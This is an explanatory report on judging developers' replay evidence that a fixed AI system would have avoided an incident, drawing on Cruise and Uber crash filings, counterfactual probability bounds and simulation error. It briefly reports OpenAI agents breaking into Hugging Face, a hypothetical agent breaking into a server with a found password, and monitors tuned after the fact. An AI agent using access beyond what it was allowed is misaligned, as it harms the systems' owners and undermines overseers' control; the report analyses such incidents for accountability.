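# How far to trust a developer's replay showing that a fixed AI system would have avoided an incident

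## What a developer claims when it says the fix would have prevented the incident

After an AI system causes harm, its developer usually changes the system and then tells someone, often a regulator, that the changed system would not have done the same thing. If the developer shows any evidence, it is normally a rerun, in which engineers feed the recording of the event to the changed system and watch what happens. Self-driving car companies have made such claims for years, and developers of language models now make them too.

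A well-known claim of this kind came from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A month later, Cruise filed its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise traced the dragging to its collision detection subsystem, the software that recognizes a crash and selects what the car does next. The subsystem had registered a side impact and made the car pull out of traffic. Cruise wrote that with a software update it had since developed, the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident".

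Cruise did not explain in the filing how it knew this. It mentioned "extensive simulation tests" and a review of past driving data, but it used them to work out whether and when the failure could happen again. After about three weeks, it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. That estimate is for the old software, since Cruise applied it to driving "prior to the software update" in a public statement reprinted in James's *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software* (2023). Cruise gave no matching figure for the new software in the filing. It also did not say there whether its engineers had run the October 2 recording through the update, how many times, or whether the old software dragged the pedestrian again under the same test. In NHTSA's form of the filing, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety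 Recall Report* (2023), the entry for the cause of the defect is "NR", for "not reported".

The recurrence estimate does show why anyone would want a rerun, because ordinary driving is a very slow way to find out whether a fix for a rare failure works. If the true rate was one per 10 million miles and the update changed nothing, a fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving 10 million miles without a repeat. It would have to drive about 30 million miles to bring that chance down to 5%, or about 300 million if the true rate was one per 100 million miles.

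Cruise had made the same kind of statement a year earlier. On June 3, 2022, one of its cars was making an unprotected left turn (across oncoming traffic without a green arrow) when another car approached at about 40 mph in a right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Gizmodo reported two injuries. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise wrote that its newer software "would have selected a different path that averted the collision". The filing describes no method beyond the words "Cruise has determined". The newer software was a regular release, dated July 6, that improved prediction "in various ways" and made other changes, so a reader can't tell which change would have changed the car's path. Cruise counted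 one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns before the release. In public, Cruise made a weaker claim, calling its cars "even better equipped to prevent this singular, exceptional event" (Euronews, 2022).

After one of its cars ran into the back of a city bus on March 23, 2023, Cruise updated the fleet within two days. In a separate *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) from April, it wrote that the issue "would not recur", again with no method. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) dealt with sudden braking when other road users were close behind, which may have contributed to eight collisions. Cruise claimed only that its updates had "significantly reduced the risk", and it had given NHTSA fleet data on how often the braking occurred. This is a weaker claim than saying the problem would not recur, but fleet data can contradict it.

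In fairness to Cruise, the official form has no field for a test. It has fields for what the remedy is, how it differs from the old part and when it went into production. Federal rules require a manufacturer to describe its remedy, as NHTSA reminded Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in a 2026 letter about a recall over flooded roads.

### Incidents, logs, fixes and replays

An *incident* here is an event in which an AI system in use or under test caused harm or broke a limit people had set for it. The *log* is the record of what the system received, computed and did, and of its surroundings. For a self-driving car, the log contains data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), the software's label for each nearby object, and the steering and braking commands. For a language-model agent, a program in which a language model works through a task by running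 commands and using tools, it contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, and every command with its result. A *fix* is any change the developer makes afterwards to prevent a repeat, whether to the model, its instructions, its software or its monitoring. The *original version* is the system as it was at the incident, and the *patched version* is the system with the fix. A *replay*, which engineers of self-driving cars call resimulation, runs a system again from the recorded conditions of the incident.

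Uber disclosed more about a replay than Cruise did. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the history of her movement at each switch. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber how its later changes would have affected the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started controlled braking more than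 4 seconds before that time.

An outsider can use those numbers to check whether the car could have stopped. At 44 mph, or 19.7 meters per second, a car 4 seconds from impact is about 79 meters away. To stop in that distance, it has to slow by v²/2d, or about 2.5 meters per second squared, and the braking limit of Uber's system at the time of the crash was 7. So if the new software detected and braked as Uber reported, the car could have stopped before reaching her. Nobody can do this calculation for Cruise. But the inputs still come from Uber. The investigators wrote "ATG reported" and "ATG stated" (ATG was Uber's self-driving division), and they described no run of their own and no run of the old software by the same method. The September version also contained "other changes" beyond the ones on the list, so Uber's replay tested six months of development along with the fix.

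Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done in the same crash if Uber had not switched it off. According to the NTSB's final report, Volvo ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Running such variations shows an investigator how much the result depends on details that no one knows exactly.

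### Who weighs the claim, and what depends on it

Safety boards such as the NTSB look for causes beyond the software as well as in it. For Tempe, the NTSB named as probable cause the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and found that Uber's poor safety management contributed. A software replay has no bearing on either. Regulators such as NHTSA deal with defects and recalls, state agencies grant and revoke permits to drive, and courts decide who pays. A safety board and a regulator can investigate the same problem. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the NTSB joined NHTSA in investigating Waymo cars that had failed to stop for school buses. For language-model agents, the investigators may be outside evaluators whom the developer lets in. *Brief independent investigation of agents'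 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The decision about when to return a system to service rests on the developer's claim. After the June 2022 crash, Cruise turned off unprotected left turns across its fleet, then gradually restored them after it released the July software. In 2023 it promised to install the update before any driverless car returned to the road. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into closed construction zones, and according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company was still developing a remedy. Waymo's return to the freeways will presumably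 depend on a claim about that remedy.

A regulator may also consider the developer's claim when deciding when to close an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which records the end of the agency's investigation into Cruise and pedestrians, quotes Cruise's statement about October 2 and mentions no test of it. NHTSA did not have to rely on that statement alone, because Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was on public roads. The agency can also reverse a decision to close an investigation. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency began asking whether a 2025 Waymo software recall had worked.

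A developer that shows its update would have prevented an injury also shows that a safer version was possible, which can hurt it in a lawsuit. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk. It bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, although a court may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that.

### The argument behind the sentence

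"The patched version would have avoided the incident" is the conclusion of an argument, and developers seldom write the argument down. It has five premises:

1. The log holds what mattered to the outcome.
2. The original version, replayed by the same method, fails again.
3. The simulated world responds to the system as the real one would have.
4. The fix made the difference, and not chance or tuning to this one case.
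5. The version in the replay is the version that the developer deploys.

Prosecutors later wrote, in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the car's detection system did not detect the pedestrian underneath it. If the sensors hardly registered her, engineers may have had to reconstruct her position by hand, which makes the replay a different test from rerunning the raw sensor data in the log. Running the original software in the same simulation guards against a bad reconstruction. If the original software also keeps the car stopped, the simulation has left out whatever caused the dragging, and the patched car's good behavior there is not evidence that the fix would have prevented it.

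How the simulated world responds to the fixed system matters more for some claims than for others. Uber's recording shows a pedestrian crossing in front of a car that did not brake for her. About a second before impact, she looked over her shoulder towards it. If the car had begun to slow four seconds before impact, she might have hurried, stopped or turned back, and we can't tell which from the recording. Cruise's claim depends less on such reactions because its patched car only had to stay where it was, so very little of the world's response had to be made up for the simulation.

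A single good run may be luck, because many AI systems behave differently from run to run. The fix may also be tuned to the incident, because the people who write it know exactly what went wrong. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had made its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". That is a sensible way to search old records for similar behavior, but it means the incident is no longer a fair test of that monitor. The risk grows when readers extend the claim to other cases. Krisher (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, described Cruise cars as remaining stationary "in similar cases". Cruise wrote that the update "remedies the issue", but the only case it described the update as handling was October 2.

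A regulator deciding what to allow next month needs to know whether the replayed version has been deployed, though the answer doesn't change what would have happened on October 2. When Cruise filed, the update was running only on its test fleet, with human supervisors, and the driverless cars were to get it later.

An investigator who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be about 59% sure that all five hold (0.9 to the fifth power). The premises are surely not independent, and a false premise would leave the conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false, so the figure only illustrates that an investigator can be confident in each premise and much less confident in all five together. Claims about language models rest on the same premises, including OpenAI's statement that the guardrails on its public products "would have detected" the Hugging Face intrusion.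 Each premise gets its own test below.

### The case for listening to developers

Often only the developer has the system and the data. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the dataset and the playback of the crash, and only Uber could have run its September 2018 software. The NTSB checked the speed and motion data against Volvo's own control modules and found them consistent, but those modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact and could not show how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian. Regulators also start out dependent on the developer. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email about 19 illegal passes of school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a software fix.

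Developers also have reason to want a fix that works. Cruise lost its California permits within weeks of the dragging, paused its whole driverless fleet and hired an outside engineering firm to find the root cause, and a second dragging would have been ruinous. But a company under that pressure also has reason to want its cars back on the road soon, and engineers who need a fix to work may be easily convinced that it does.

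Developers can also be penalized for false reports. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, the company paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and had to report its material software updates every 90 days. In November 2024 it admitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. These penalties are a deterrent, but in both cases a video showed what the reports had omitted, and no video can show what a car would have done with different software. To prove that a developer lied when it said a fix would have prevented an incident, a prosecutor would need the log, both versions of the software and a rerun, and would have to show that the company knew the claim was false when it made it. The penalties therefore give developers more reason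 to be honest about what happened than to be careful about what would have happened.

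## What "would have avoided" can mean

A developer who writes that a fix "would have avoided" an incident may mean that this one incident would not have happened, as Cruise wrote of the dragging on October 2. The developer may also mean that incidents of this kind will not happen again, as Cruise wrote after the bus crash, or only that they will happen less often, as Cruise claimed about sudden braking in 2024.

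One of these claims can be true while the others are false. A fix that halves the rate of a failure might not have prevented the October 2 collision, and a fix tuned so closely to that night that it works only there would have prevented the collision but barely changed the rate. Fleet data can support or contradict a claim about rates, and a single repeat refutes "never again". Nobody can observe whether the claim about October 2 is true, because the patched version wasn't driving that night. A replay of one recording bears most directly on that claim, which is also the more useful one to a court deciding who pays for one injury. A regulator deciding whether to let the cars back on the road mostly needs the rate.

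### Behavior, alarms and prevention

Developers also use "avoided" loosely for different results. A replay shows engineers that the patched system acts differently, but they still have to work out whether the difference prevents harm. Uber reported that its newer software would have braked earlier, but showing that the car could have stopped took a separate calculation about speed and distance. New behavior can also cause harm. A patched car that brakes hard for a pedestrian might avoid hitting them but be hit from behind by a truck.

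An alarm prevents harm only if someone notices it, believes it and stops the system in time. Suppose a new monitor would have flagged a dangerous run with probability 0.9, and staff would have stopped a flagged run in time with probability 0.5. Then the monitor would have prevented the harm with probability 0.45, but a developer who replays only the monitor measures the 0.9. OpenAI's statement that its guardrails "would have detected" the Hugging Face intrusion is a claim about an alarm. An automatic cutoff doesn't depend on staff, but it still has to act before the harmful command finishes.

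### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard procedure for working out what would have happened. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) calls its steps abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the hidden conditions from what did happen, action means changing one thing, and prediction means working out what follows under those same conditions.

Each step has a counterpart in a replay. For abduction, engineers use the log to reconstruct things they can't see directly, such as where a pedestrian was standing, how slippery the road was, or which random numbers the software drew. For action, they replace the original version with the patched one and change nothing else. Uber's replay didn't meet this condition, because its September 2018 software contained other changes besides the fix. For prediction, engineers run the patched version and simulate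 how the world responds.

Abduction is the easiest of these to skip, and Pearl gives an example of what goes wrong. A fire needs a lit match and oxygen, and two fair coins determine whether each is present. If someone makes sure that a match is lit, a fire starts half the time. If we also know that there was no fire before anyone intervened, we can rule out the case where both were present. Only one of the three remaining, equally likely cases has oxygen, so lighting a match would have started a fire with probability 1/3. If a single coin had determined both, the absence of fire would mean there was no oxygen, and lighting a match would have done nothing. An experimenter who lights matches in fresh rooms sees fires half the time in both setups. Similarly, a developer who tests the patched version on typical street crossings learns less about the crossing where the car hit someone than about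 crossings in general.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an older account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals (revised 2025). Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. In 1979 he ranked the criteria for similarity: first avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, then keeping history exactly as it was for as long as possible, then avoiding small violations. For a replay, this suggests leaving the recording untouched until late, swapping in the patched version, and letting ordinary physics determine what follows. This is close to Pearl's procedure, but Pearl requires an explicit model of how things work, while Lewis relies on a ranking of similarities.

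Lewis's ranking has trouble with chance. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss and the coin then lands heads. A friend says, "If you had bet heads, you would have won." That sounds right, although the friend is changing your choice while holding fixed a random event that came after it. Lewis admitted he didn't know what to make of such cases. Developers face the same problem when they decide whether to give the patched version the random numbers that the original version drew.

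Courts use a simpler version, the "but for" test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020) describes it as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Several causes of the same event can pass this test, as when one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal a turn. In the Tempe crash, both the software and the distracted operator could pass it. In civil cases, Pearl notes, the plaintiff has to show only a probability above 50% that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

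### Why failure rates do not settle the single case

When a system behaves differently from run to run, engineers can run it thousands of times from the same state and measure how often it fails. That failure rate does not establish what would have happened during the incident.

In Pearl's extreme case, a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin toss correctly. Experiments would show that heads and tails each win half the time, so switching guesses has no effect on the win rate. But a player who has just won knows for certain that the other guess would have lost.

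In a less extreme case, suppose the original version fails 10% of the time from the incident's recorded starting state, and the patched version fails 5% of the time. Given that the original version failed on the day, the chance that the patched version would have failed too is not necessarily 5%.

Suppose everything random in the system and its surroundings has 1,000 equally likely settings. The original version fails in 100 of them and the patched version in 50. Since the original version did fail, the actual setting was one of those 100. The probability that the patched version would have avoided the incident depends on how many of its 50 failures are among those 100, and the two failure rates don't determine that number.

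| How the two sets of failures overlap | Settings in which both fail | Chance that the patched version would also have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The patched version fails only where the original does | 50 | 50% |
| The failures are statistically independent | 5 | 5% |
| The versions never fail in the same setting | 0 | 0% |

The general bounds follow from the same counting. Call the original version's failure rate a and the patched version's b. The settings in which both fail cannot make up a larger share than the smaller of a and b. Their share also cannot be less than a + b − 1, because otherwise the two sets of failures together would take up more than all the settings, and it cannot be less than zero. Dividing by a, the share in which the original version fails, gives:

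max(0, a + b − 1) / a ≤ chance that the patched version would also have failed ≤ min(a, b) / a

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, the chance lies between 0 and 50%.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, bound the "probability of necessity", the chance that the harm would have been absent without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here the supposed cause is running the original version instead of the patched one. Their formula puts the probability of necessity between max(0, a − b) / a and min(a, 1 − b) / a, or between 50% and 100% in the example. It assumes that nothing hidden influenced both which version ran and whether it failed. Engineers can satisfy that assumption by picking the version themselves and starting both from the same state. Tian and Pearl describe the bounds as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding assumptions or other kinds of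 data.

The developer's case is weakest in the row of the table where the fix does no damage. In that row, the patched version fails only where the original also fails. It has removed half the old failures and added none, yet the chance that it would have prevented this incident is only 50%. If the two versions never fail in the same setting, the patched version would certainly have prevented this incident, but it has also introduced a new set of failures half as large as the old one. A developer can therefore prove that a fix would have avoided a particular incident even when the fix causes failures elsewhere.

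The lower bound on prevention is 1 − b/a whenever b is smaller than a. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposure more than doubles the rate of harm. The equivalent for software is that the fix has to cut the failure rate by more than half before an investigator can say, without assuming anything about the randomness, that it would probably have prevented the incident. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% guarantees at least a 90% chance of prevention. If the original version fails on every run from that state, the range shrinks to a single number, 1 − b. The ambiguity is therefore worst for failures that are rare even from the incident's own starting state. For those, a single clean run of the patched version is also very weak evidence that the fix works, because an original version with a 10% failure rate would pass nine times out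 of ten.

Other data can sometimes narrow the range. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over a drug that raises deaths in a trial from 14 to 16 per 1,000. The trial alone shows only that the chance the drug was necessary for a given user's death is at least 12.5%. They then add records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In those records, deaths among people who avoided the drug account for everyone who would have died without it, so the drug killed every user who died. The records help because the choice to take the drug was linked to hidden facts about the patient. A developer that pushes each release to its whole fleet at once is unlikely to have comparable records.

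*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a general formula for the bounds that covers any number of discrete outcomes, which would let an investigator treat a near miss, an injury and a death separately. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing part of the causal structure, such as that a car hits pedestrians only after misclassifying them, can narrow the range. Even with these results, the rates alone are not sufficient.

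Another response is to change the claim. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that "would" statements are false whenever there was a real chance of things going otherwise, which makes most everyday "would" statements false. That standard is harsh, but it suggests a good alternative wording for developers: "had the patched version been running, there would have been a 95% chance of avoiding the incident". Engineers can check that statement by rerunning the patched version from the recorded state. The statement describes the chance before anything went wrong, so it doesn't use the fact that the original version then failed.

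### Reusing the random draws

A developer who wants a definite answer about the single case can give both versions the same random numbers, a method simulation engineers call common random numbers. If the log contains the original draws, the patched version produces one result, and the range from 0 to 50% seems to disappear.

It disappears because the developer has chosen how each version turns random numbers into behavior. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the original version fails when the number is below 0.10. One programmer writes the patched version to fail below 0.05, so it would have failed in half the cases where the original did. Another programmer writes it to fail above 0.95, so it would have failed in none of them. Both patched versions fail 5% of the time, so no amount of testing for failure rates could tell them apart.

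Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a principled way to choose. Their method gives each possible outcome a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the outcome with the highest score happens. This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst infers which random numbers could have given the observed outcome the highest score, keeps them, substitutes the new probabilities and checks which outcome now scores highest.

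This method is attractive because it has a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. The result can switch from what happened to another outcome only if the change made that outcome relatively more likely. Cruder methods can violate this. In Oberst and Sontag's example, a change makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 exactly as likely as before, but one way of using the random numbers still switches the result from 2 to 3. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies that a fix that lowers the failure rate never causes a failure the original version would have avoided. The method therefore gives 50% in the worked example, the answer least favorable to the developer.

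But stability is an assumption, and Oberst and Sontag write that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data", since many mechanisms fit the same frequencies equally well. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge later criticism that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

Engineers can read the code to see exactly how the original version used random numbers to make its choices. But they can't tell from the code whether the patched version, running live on the day, would have drawn the same numbers at the same moments, and there is no recording of that run to check. An engineer may also have picked the sampling code for speed, years before anyone thought of using it to decide whether a fix would have prevented an injury.

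The problem is easy to see in language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to a list of probabilities. Chatzi and colleagues saved the state of the random number generator at each token, changed one word in a finished text and regenerated the rest with the same draws. Setting the same seed at the start is not enough, because the draws have to line up with the tokens. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written a sad story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers renamed her Maeve. The new story followed the old one for a while but ended happily. Across 4,000 altered answers from two models, reusing the draws kept the text closer to the original than fresh draws did, but not identical to it.

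Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, studied something closer to a patch. They asked what a given text would have been if a modified model had written it, and they inferred plausible random draws from the text when nobody had saved the real ones. One modification edited the model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. This narrow edit still changed unrelated sentences begun from Wikipedia by about 10% to 15%. On 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that small differences in word choice build up quickly as the model writes. An agent that works for hours makes far more choices than a model finishing a sentence, so its patched run will probably diverge from the recorded one early. After that, the old draws apply to different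 decisions, and reusing them is little better than drawing new ones.

Researchers can adjust how closely a counterfactual text follows the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses the recovered randomness to control how similar each version is to a reference text. If a developer used such a control in a replay, an investigator would want to know how it was set. A developer that reports a single answer from reused draws should also give the two failure rates, so that readers can work out the whole range.

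A definite answer can also be wrong because the model of the world is missing something. Oberst and Sontag deliberately built such a case with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. They hid blood glucose and diabetes from the model that predicted how patients would respond, then trained a treatment policy on that model. Replaying the patients' records through the model suggested that about 10% of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. In the full simulator, the new policy did worse than the one that had treated them. Because the model left out glucose, the new policy would have stopped treating one patient while their glucose was dangerously low. The Gumbel-max method did not correct this, because it deals only with the randomness.

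### When the patched system would never have been there

The patched version might have acted differently an hour before the incident and never met the situation at all. For example, a patched robotaxi might have pulled away from a traffic light two seconds later and been a block away when the pedestrian fell into the road. Does that count as avoiding the incident?

A fixed system "would have avoided" an incident, in the sense of the "but for" test, if the incident would not have happened but for the fault that was fixed. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a Pennsylvania trolley driver was exceeding the limit of eight miles an hour when a tree blew down on his car. The borough argued that his speed had caused the injury, because at a lower speed he would not have been under the tree when it fell. The court called this timing "the merest chance", since a slower car might just as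 easily have arrived as the tree came down, and a faster one might have been safely past. Justice Fell added that the case might have been different if the tree had already been lying across the track, because then speed could have kept the driver from stopping.

By the same reasoning, the two-second delay is not evidence that the fix made the car safer. Almost any change to the software, including one that made the car more dangerous, would have put it in a different place at that moment. It would be true that the fixed system would have avoided this incident, but that would not support a claim about the rate of incidents.

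A patched system that avoids an incident by acting differently an hour earlier can still be a real improvement. Suppose a language-model agent broke into a server with a password it had picked up an hour before. One patched version doesn't find the password because it happens to open the files in a different order, while another finds it but leaves it alone because the task doesn't call for it. Neither breaks in, so replaying the whole hour gives the same result for both. Engineers can tell them apart by running many variations of that hour and counting how often each version ends up with a password it shouldn't have. They can also start the replay after the agent has the password and see what each version does with it.

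A replay that starts late can put the patched version into trouble that only the original version would have got into. For example, a patched car that would have slowed down at the previous corner begins the replay at full speed. This makes the test unfairly hard on a fix that works by keeping the system out of danger. An early start can make a fix look effective when it avoided the incident only by an accident of timing. An investigator should therefore ask where the replay began, when the two versions first acted differently, and whether the result holds from both an early and a late start.

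## Replaying recorded driving through new software

In a driving replay, engineers run the patched software on a computer and feed it the recording as if the data were arriving live. The early part is good evidence because the camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements are real, and the patched version would have received the same ones on the day if it had driven the same way up to that point. Engineers can check when it detects a pedestrian, how it classifies her and where it predicts she will go. They must start the replay several seconds before the moment they want to check, because software that tracks moving objects needs some history.

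Replay runs into difficulty when the patched software acts differently from the original. Suppose it brakes at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s (about 45 mph). A real car would be 0.9 meters behind its recorded position after half a second, 3.5 meters behind after one second, and 14 meters behind after two. But the images still come from the recorded positions and the speed readings still show 45 mph, so the software receives data that look like brake failure. Other road users also move as they did in the recording and don't react to the braking.

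In an *open-loop* replay, the recording runs on unchanged whatever the software does. In a *closed-loop* replay, a simulator moves the car as the software commands, then works out what the sensors would have picked up from the new position and how other people would have responded. An open-loop replay can show when the patched version would have started to brake, but engineers need a separate calculation or a closed-loop replay to work out whether the car would have stopped in time. The closed-loop replay gives an answer, but once the patched version drives differently from the original, the replay relies on a model of the world, and each part of that model adds an error.

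### Other road users

The simplest closed-loop replay moves the car and leaves everyone else on their recorded paths. This is reasonable for a very short time. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, 2026) keep other traffic on its recorded paths only for about the first second after the car changes its behavior, because human drivers need roughly that long to notice and react.

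After that, the replay can make the fix look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If the patched car brakes, a recorded truck behind it will drive straight into it, although the real driver would probably have braked too. A recorded pedestrian will keep walking and clear the lane just before the patched car arrives, although the real one might have frozen in the headlights.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the first kind of error. The researchers took 2,636 scenes from a large set of recorded drives and gave the self-driving car a different but physically possible path for the next eight seconds. When the other road users kept to their recorded paths, at least one of them collided with the car in 83% of the scenes. This is not the error rate of a typical replay, because the researchers picked scenes in which others needed to react, but incidents often involve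 such scenes.

The usual remedy is a traffic model, software trained on recorded driving that controls how each simulated road user responds. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested six such models. When road users simply followed their recorded paths, an average of 0.98 per scene hit the car and were at fault. The three best models cut that to about 0.14, and the worst only to 0.62. The researchers had chosen conflicts that reasonable behavior could avoid, so many of the remaining collisions probably result from errors in the traffic model.

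The same models score much better under the more common test, in which the traffic model also drives the self-driving car. SMART, one of the best, averaged 0.0125 collisions in that test and about 11 times as many, 0.1419, when something else controlled the car. A model that drives everyone can coordinate their moves, which it can't do with a patched car whose next move it doesn't know. A good realism score is also a poor guide to how well a model reacts. The model CATK beat SMART on realism but did slightly worse at reacting. So a developer that cites a realism score for its simulator hasn't shown that the simulated traffic responds properly to a car that leaves the recorded path. An investigator should ask for a test in which something other than the traffic model controls the car. They should also ask how often the traffic model updates its plans, because Zhang, Peng and colleagues found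 that the update rate changed the results too.

### Sensor data that nobody recorded

Once the car leaves its recorded path, engineers also have to supply the images its cameras would have taken from the new position. One approach is to rebuild the scene in three dimensions from the recording and draw it from that position. *Cam2Sim* (2026) does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft colored blobs, and places the result in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In a small test on one real urban scene, a camera-based driving system behaved more like it had in reality when given these images than when given ordinary simulator graphics.

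Another approach is to have a video model generate the new view. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that two public models frequently produced fluent video that left out the event in question, although developers often describe these "world models" as able to show what would have happened. In a typical case, a car approaches an intersection and another car comes out of a side street. The researchers gave each model the recording up to just before the second car appeared, along with a new path for the first car, and had it generate the next second of video. Since the scenes came from a simulator, they could rerun the same world with the new path to see what would have happened. They scored each video from 0, if it resembled a run in which the second car never came out, to 1, if it matched the simulator's rerun. On the side-street cases, the two models scored 0.29 and 0.25.

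The models had skipped abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps. Nothing in the earlier video showed that the car was about to emerge, so a model given only that video had no basis for including it. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues used the rest of the recording to place the observed objects in the new view, the scores rose to 0.75 and 0.74. The models still had to invent whatever the original camera never saw, such as the space behind a parked bus. That is a serious gap if the replay is meant to show when a child behind the bus would have become visible.

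A replay therefore has to keep the events the patched car could not have influenced and let the others change. The car in the side street would have come out anyway, but the driver behind the patched car would have responded to its brake lights. *ReactDrive* (2026) attempts to model such responses by generating video in which other road users react to the car's new path. Human judges preferred its videos to those of competing models. That is weak evidence that a replay is accurate, because people can judge whether a reaction looks natural but not whether the driver in the incident would have reacted that way.

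The simulated car is another source of error. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) explains that the same command moves a real vehicle and a simulated one differently because of control delays, tire grip and the steering ratio. The delays and grip matter most for a fix that depends on hard braking.

### How far simulation departs from reality

Researchers can measure the combined error by running the same test in simulation and on a real vehicle. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did this with a small vehicle on an indoor track with obstacles. On the harder layout, a laser-based system failed four of eight real runs but none of eight simulated ones, while a camera-based system failed none of five real runs but all five simulated ones. In a room it had not seen in training, the camera-based system failed all three real runs and passed all three simulated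 ones.

So the simulator gave the same driving system a falsely bad result in one room and a falsely good one in the other. The tests involved few runs and a vehicle much simpler than a robotaxi, so they can't be used to estimate a commercial simulator's error rate. But they show that simulator error can reverse the result.

The researchers then gave the laser-based system the true positions of the obstacles, so it did not have to detect them. It passed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. Its earlier failures in real runs had come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean. When the researchers drove the real vehicle and blended simulated obstacles into its real sensor data, the system again failed four of eight runs. Real sensor data appear to matter a great deal when the original failure came from perception.

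Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of gaps between simulation and reality in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. Of these, 94% reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Using more than one group does not by itself establish which discrepancies change a test's result. Even if a developer shows that its simulated images closely resemble real ones, an investigator would still not know whether the remaining difference could turn a collision into a near miss.

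### What Uber reran after Tempe

The NTSB published two accounts of Uber's replay, which describe slightly different tests. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* in the investigation's public docket, Uber ran a "simulation of the sensor data from the crash" through its September 2018 software. According to the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, "including all environmental features and known pedestrian positions".

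The difference matters because the original software had failed at perception. If Uber played the raw recording to the new software, the replay tested whether that software could do better with the same radar echoes and laser points. If engineers rebuilt the scene and placed a simulated pedestrian at the known positions, the new software may have had an easier job, as the laser-based system did on the indoor track. Uber reported the distance at which the software classified the pedestrian, so some form of perception must have been running, but neither account makes clear whether its input was recorded or simulated.

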